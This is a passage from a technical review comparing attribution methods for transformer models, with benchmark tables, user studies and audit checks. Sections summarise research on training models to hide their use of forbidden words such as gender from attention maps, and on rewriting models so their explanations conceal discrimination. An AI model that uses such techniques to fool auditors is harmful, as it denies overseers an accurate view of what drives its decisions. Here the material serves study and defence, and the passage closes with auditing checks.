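Achtibat and colleagues also measured overlap, which is the number of tokens that had a positive score and belonged to the marked answer, divided by the number that met at least one of these conditions.

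| Method | Mixtral 8x7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rollout | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| CP-LRP | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to attention | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| AtMan | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Gradient-weighted rollout usually put its top score inside the answer but spread positive scores over much of the passage, so its overlap was low. AtMan had the best overlap on Mixtral. But in the perturbation test on IMDB reviews with LLaMA 2, AtMan scored −0.20 and Grad-CAM −0.82, both worse than random. These results come from different models, but they fit the other evidence that attention-based methods do best on questions whose answers are in the text.

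The test assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues concede is "not entirely accurate". If the passage says that someone "was born in Paris", a model asked for the birthplace also needs "born" to identify Paris as the answer. A map that highlights both words may describe the model better but gets a lower overlap score.

Lee and Millan Arias scored their explanations separately against the labelled answer and the answer the model gave. The top-ranked token from their LRP implementation fell inside the labelled answer in 93.70% of cases on RoBERTa-large and 95.06% on Flan-T5-large, and inside the model's own answer in 97.47% and 98.64%. The second comparison is closer to a test of faithfulness, because when a model chooses the wrong passage, a faithful attribution should point to that passage. It may also be an easy test for RoBERTa. RoBERTa scores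 every position as a possible start or end of the answer, and the residual path connects each score directly to the token at that position.

A stronger design would check what the model uses before grading the explanations. Bastings and colleagues do this by adding artificial examples to a real dataset, with an inserted token that determines the label. They train one model on the original data and another on the mixture, and confirm that both do about equally well on the original test set. They then test the second model on examples that all contain the inserted token. High accuracy on these examples indicates that the model has learned the shortcut, so a faithful method should rank the token near the top. But the test covers only shortcuts simple enough to insert into the data.

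### Locating objects in photographs

For images, the known answer is usually the position of the object. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Two of the researchers had also worked on HiLRP. The team could apply rollout and AttnLRP only to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, because the other networks lack a suitable classification token or use attention for which the AttnLRP toolkit has no rules.

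| Method on ViT-B/16 | Pointing game (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 | 0.126 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.023 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.699 | 0.406 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 | 0.692 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.706 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 2.692 | 0.640 |

The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a rectangle around the object. These rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, and a random pixel falls inside one about 61% of the time. Rollout's score of 0.64 is therefore barely better than chance, while AttnLRP's 0.83 is more than halfway from chance to a perfect score.

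SmoothGrad scored slightly higher than AttnLRP here, although Achtibat and colleagues found it no better than random in their perturbation test on the same architecture. The pointing game checks only a map's highest-scoring pixel, so a map can score well even if it ranks the other pixels poorly. It may also have helped that Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every score before applying any measure, which removes errors in the direction of a pixel's influence.

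Taking absolute values can also harm a signed method, though it doesn't affect Rollout, which has no negative scores. If a spoon counts against the class "monkey", AttnLRP can give it a negative score. Taking the absolute value makes the spoon look like evidence for "monkey", and if that value is the largest in the map, the pointing game records a miss.

The pointing game works only if the network recognises the object from the object itself. If a classifier identifies horses by a watermark, a faithful map would highlight the watermark and fail the test. The large rectangles also make the test too easy to pass. When Nishankar and colleagues instead measured the share of each map's total score inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's result on a Swin transformer fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network, but they did not run this stricter test on rollout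 or AttnLRP.

### Stable maps

Rollout's best result was on max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues define as the largest change in an attribution $\Phi$ within a small distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \leq r} \lVert \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) \rVert.$$

Nishankar and colleagues estimated each method's stability from three slightly altered copies of each image. Rollout scored 0.090 and AttnLRP 0.926, with lower scores meaning greater stability, so rollout was about ten times as stable by this measure.

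Stability has some value, because a map that changes completely when the image barely changes is hard to trust. But Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation is a constant one, which contains no information about the prediction. A program that drew the same bright spot in the middle of every photograph would get a perfect max-sensitivity of zero without using the network. It would probably also score higher than rollout in the pointing game, because the objects' rectangles are usually large and central.

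The sparseness column suggests that flatness explains much of rollout's stability, since a map that gives every region a similar score has little room to change. Sparseness is high when a few pixels hold most of the total score, so flat maps have low sparseness. The three methods with the flattest maps on ViT-B/16 (RISE, rollout and SmoothGrad) were also the three most stable.

Max-sensitivity also ignores changes in the model's prediction. If a small alteration to an image changes the prediction from "dog" to "wolf", a faithful explanation should change too, but the measure penalises that change. Stability is more informative when the compared methods are about equally faithful. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing often lowered both infidelity and sensitivity, so faithfulness and stability do not always conflict.

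### A faithfulness measure that barely separates methods

Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness correlation. For each image, the test alters 20 random sets of 224 pixels and correlates each set's total attribution score with the resulting drop in the output. On ViT-B/16, rollout scored −0.023 and AttnLRP −0.009. Across all methods and networks, the averages ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085.

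A statistical test of the 11 methods that run on all eight networks found no consistent ranking ($p = 0.57$). The test excluded rollout and AttnLRP, so it does not compare those two. The same kind of test did separate the 11 methods on the pointing game and on max-sensitivity.

The settings probably explain much of this result. Each set covers less than half a percent of the image, and what is missing can usually be inferred from the remaining pixels. With only 20 sets, a correlation between unrelated numbers would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, and the researchers observed standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces this noise but cannot restore the signs lost by taking absolute values.

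A test with larger removals did separate methods on the same architecture. Lee and Millan Arias tested ViT-B/16 by blurring patches cumulatively, four at a time, in both removal orders. The area between the two curves was 1.46 for AttnLRP, 0.10 for Integrated Gradients and −0.02 for random scores. The near-zero correlations are therefore poor evidence that all attribution methods are equally unfaithful.

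## How a partial explanation misleads its reader

An incomplete explanation misleads only when its reader comes to believe something false about what the model relied on. A developer who treats an attention map as a record of where one sublayer collected its content knows the map is incomplete and is not misled. But a reviewer who sees "superb" in dark red may well be wrong to conclude that this word decided the label.

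The case against attention-only maps is that they use only part of the network, while readers take them as explanations of the whole decision. The rest of the network can change which tokens matter most, or whether they count for or against the prediction. Nobody disputes that the maps are partial, but how often the omitted parts change the explanation and what readers conclude from the maps are empirical questions.

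### Evidence with the wrong sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, look for one specific error, which is presenting evidence against a prediction as evidence for it. The tester takes the token or image region $x^*$ whose score $w(x^*)$ has the largest absolute value, removes it, and records the change in the model's confidence in its predicted class $\hat y$:

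$$\Delta C = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x \setminus x^*).$$

The explanation fails on that input if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Suppose attention gives its largest weight to "slow" in the earlier sentence with "great", "acting", "the" and "slow". Removing "slow" raises the score from 8 to 10, so $\Delta C = -2$. The attention weight is positive, so this counts as a violation.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the input in three ways and averaged the results. They deleted the parts, blocked attention to them, or replaced them with a mask token or zero vector. The transformers they tested, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answer questions about images. Their other models are mostly recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention layer.

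| Method | Violations, other attention models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention times vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Rollout | not tested | 43.4% |
| Input×Gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention times gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Chefer and colleagues' first method | not tested | 26.5% |
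| Their later version, without LRP | not tested | 21.2% |

On the transformers, raw attention and rollout got the sign of their top region wrong almost as often as random scores. Gradient weighting roughly halved this error rate. The best method has no negative scores either, so a method can avoid most of these errors even if it cannot show opposing evidence. Input×Gradient covers every operation but did slightly worse than random, so full coverage did not help by itself. The test did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

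On one visual question-answering dataset, multiplying raw attention by the gradient reduced the violation rate from 40% to 6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the gradient's sign, but in their ablation, using only the sign gave 27% and using only the absolute size gave 25%. Scores built from absolute sizes are never negative, so they can improve only by putting a different region at the top. Choosing the right region therefore seems to matter about as much as knowing the direction of its effect.

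Perturbation curves can hide these errors. On the transformers, raw attention scored better than one-layer attention times gradient on a curve of performance against the share of input removed (0.477 versus 0.538, lower is better), although raw attention's top region had the wrong sign far more often. The curve averages over many removals, so one bad region at the top has little effect on it, but readers look at that region first.

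The violation rates probably overstate how often a reader would be seriously misled. The test treats a rise in confidence of 0.001 the same as a rise of 0.5. If a region hardly affects the answer, the sign of $\Delta C$ is nearly random, which pushes every method's violation rate towards 50%.

### The same map for two classes

Chefer and colleagues compared maps for photographs that contain two objects from different classes. Raw attention and rollout do not depend on the class being explained, so each gave a single map for both objects. The early forms of LRP start from a chosen class but still produced nearly the same map for both. Among the existing methods, only Grad-CAM gave different maps, and Chefer and colleagues found those maps unconvincing. Their own method highlighted the object belonging to the chosen class.

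If the network classifies the earlier photograph of a monkey and a spoon as "monkey" and rollout highlights both objects, the map doesn't show that the spoon helped to identify the monkey, though a reader may conclude that it did. The map also can't explain why "monkey" scored higher than "spoon". An explanation would have to account for the difference between the two scores, but rollout produces the same map for both classes, so subtracting one map from the other leaves zero everywhere.

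The problem is hard to see in photographs of a single object, because a map of whatever stands out looks like an explanation of the object's class. When Chefer and colleagues compared maps with annotated outlines of objects, rollout correctly classified 73.5% of pixels as object or background, while full LRP managed 51.1%. Rollout's maps are therefore fairly plausible. But if the network mistook a dog for a wolf, rollout would highlight the animal just as neatly, and the developer would learn nothing about the mistake.

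### One name in a film review

Ali and colleagues show how several methods explain a positive prediction for a sentence from a film review. Most of the maps emphasise "best" and "virtues". The last layer's attention also clearly emphasises the name "eastwood", which CP-LRP colours only faintly.

An auditor looking for bias would draw different conclusions from the two maps. In the attention map, the model's prediction seems to depend partly on who is in the film, so the auditor might check whether other people's names affect it differently. The auditor might move on after seeing the CP-LRP map, where the prediction seems to depend mostly on words of praise. CP-LRP's better perturbation results on the same dataset are a reason to prefer its map, but they are averages and do not show which map is right for this sentence. Replacing "eastwood" with another name and running the model again would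 test the name's effect more directly.

A name that matters little in one sentence may matter in others, so moving on could also be a mistake. Ali and colleagues looked for a pattern across reviews in a public DistilBERT sentiment classifier by applying CP-LRP to the difference between the positive and negative scores and collecting the relevance of every name. Relevance was distributed similarly for male and female names, so they found no consistent gender bias. However, the names that pushed most strongly towards a positive label were common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry", while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among the most negative.

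The more common audit inserts names into a template such as "[name] is a successful [job title]". Ali and colleagues warn that such sentences may be unlike the training data and give unstable predictions. Their alternative applies CP-LRP to real reviews. Because CP-LRP holds attention weights constant, this audit would miss a name that changed the prediction only by redirecting attention to other words.

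### Models trained to hide what they use

A developer can also make attention misleading on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a model should not appear to use and added a penalty to its training objective:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_i\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of forbidden words, $\alpha_i$ is the attention to word $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still use the forbidden words, as long as its attention to them is low.

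In one task, the model had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data to encourage the model to use gender. In another task, the model predicted from a reference letter whether a university had admitted the student, and the forbidden words were the student's rank and percentile. The table shows results for BERT with attention averaged over the heads.

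| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Attention to forbidden words | With penalty: accuracy | Attention to forbidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender from pronouns | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 76.2% | under 0.1% |

With the penalty, attention to the forbidden words almost disappeared, but accuracy stayed above the level the model could reach without those words, so the model must still have been using them. On a sentiment task with irrelevant sentences attached, the method failed for two simpler models, which lost much of their accuracy as their attention to the forbidden words fell.

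The simpler models show how a network can use forbidden words while giving them little attention. One applied attention directly to word vectors and compensated for small weights by making the forbidden words' vectors longer. Measuring vector lengths, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, would reveal this. A recurrent model instead copied the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set its attention to the pronouns to zero, it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases.

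They then showed three graduate students 50 biographies with attention maps from each of several recurrent models, all of which relied on gender. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of predictions. With deceptive attention, they thought it had influenced 0%, yet they rated those maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). Three people is a very small sample, though they agreed closely.

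One objection is that this result only shows what a determined developer can do, since ordinary training contains no such penalty. The table partly supports this objection. Gender words make up 6.5% of the biographies, and BERT gave them 13.9% of its attention when trained without the penalty, so an auditor would have found a clue in that model's attention map.

In the reference letters, the ranks and percentiles received only 2.6% of BERT's average attention under ordinary training, although accuracy was 6.5 points lower without them. An auditor reading the averaged map could easily have dismissed them, even though nobody had trained the model to hide their influence. Pruthi and colleagues found that the largest share of attention these terms received from any one head was 28.9%, so averaging over heads had hidden much of the signal.

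### Whole-network maps can mislead too

Tracing every operation does not protect against a dishonest developer. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that real data occupies only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Training does not determine how the output changes in unrealistic directions, so two models can agree on all realistic inputs and have completely different gradients.

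Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. An explanation would reveal the discrimination at once. The bank now adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 × income, and rewrites the score as

$$0.9\,\text{gender} + 0.1\,\text{income} + 1000\,(0.4\,\text{income} - \text{taxes}).$$

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so it changes no decisions. For a man with an income of 1 on the bank's scale, Input×Gradient used to give 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income. It now gives 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. The attributions still add up to 1, the applicant's score, so they pass a conservation check. But a reader who looks at the largest numbers will think the bank bases its decisions on finances.

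Anders and colleagues manipulated the explanations of convolutional image classifiers. They retrained each network to keep its outputs but produce explanation maps resembling the number 42 for any image. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The attack worked on plain gradients, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP. As a defence, they propose discarding the part of an explanation that points in directions that would make the image unrealistic. This made manipulation considerably harder. Estimating these directions for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect it to be difficult for larger image datasets. They did not test transformers, so it remains unclear how easily someone could manipulate AttnLRP on a language model.

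Readers may also trust a fuller explanation more than they should. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people its predictions, along with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant detail. People who saw the most detail agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. In the group that saw the least detail, 43% mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other two groups, and nobody in any group fully identified the rule.

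The added details were accuracy figures, charts of the training data and profiles of similar candidates, so the study is only indirect evidence about attribution maps. But it suggests that a long list of signed scores that add up exactly to the output could impress people for the wrong reasons.

### What readers conclude from a map

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring false beliefs. In the study, 200 participants learned to predict a simulated classifier's decisions about time series from heatmaps that overlapped the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Their predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The small differences between versions of LRP may therefore matter less to readers than the large difference between LRP and rollout.

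Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the classifier used, and some who predicted its decisions well described the wrong one. By the definition above, they were misled. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so readers of a flawed map may not notice their misunderstanding.

User studies of image heatmaps give mixed results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 such studies, 47 of which included a comparison without heatmaps. Heatmaps helped in 55% of the 47, made no difference in 70% and did harm in 30%; the figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. The benefits were most consistent when people were looking for faults or biases in a model. The harms included agreeing with wrong predictions, and in one study medical experts saw disease in normal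 images. Most of the studies used convolutional networks. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions, which suggests that a wrong explanation can be worse than none.

Readers can also misjudge a correct saliency map. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that word length and sentence length affect how important people think a highlighted word is. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the highlighting of adjacent words has a similar effect. Neither distortion depends on how much of the network the method covers.

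Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied attention maps and concluded that they are unsuitable for increasing people's trust in a model and reliance on it. But trusting a model is different from having correct beliefs about it. None of these studies reports an experiment that showed some people an attention-only map and others a whole-network map of the same transformer's prediction, then asked both groups what the model had relied on. The claim that partial maps mislead people more than complete ones therefore rests mostly on errors in the maps themselves.

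### Checks before relying on a map

A reader who can run the model can catch many of these errors with a few extra predictions.

1. Request a map for a second class, preferably the model's next choice. If the two maps match, the method cannot explain why the model preferred one class to the other.
2. Remove the highest-scoring part and compare the class score before and after, using at least two kinds of replacement. If the score clearly rises both times, the map has probably presented opposing evidence as support. Do the same with a few parts that scored near zero, since the model may depend on them too.
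3. To look for bias, change the sensitive words themselves. Swap names or pronouns in real inputs and count how many predictions change. This works whatever the attention weights are, so it is a good test for the deceptive biography models. The swap must include every related clue, such as "Ms." and "her", or the model can still infer the original.
4. Remove inputs together if one determines the other. In the loan example, setting only taxes to zero changes the score by 400, but setting income and taxes to zero together changes it by 0.1.
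5. For a method that should conserve relevance, add up the scores and compare the total with the output. Ali and colleagues found that CP-LRP's totals stayed close to the output, with small differences probably due to biases. A large difference suggests a missing or faulty rule. A match is weak evidence, since the bank's rewritten score passes this check.
6. Find out who trained the model and whether they knew which attribution method the auditor would use. Both kinds of manipulation described above require control over training and a target method, so an outside auditor should choose the methods after receiving the model and use more than one.
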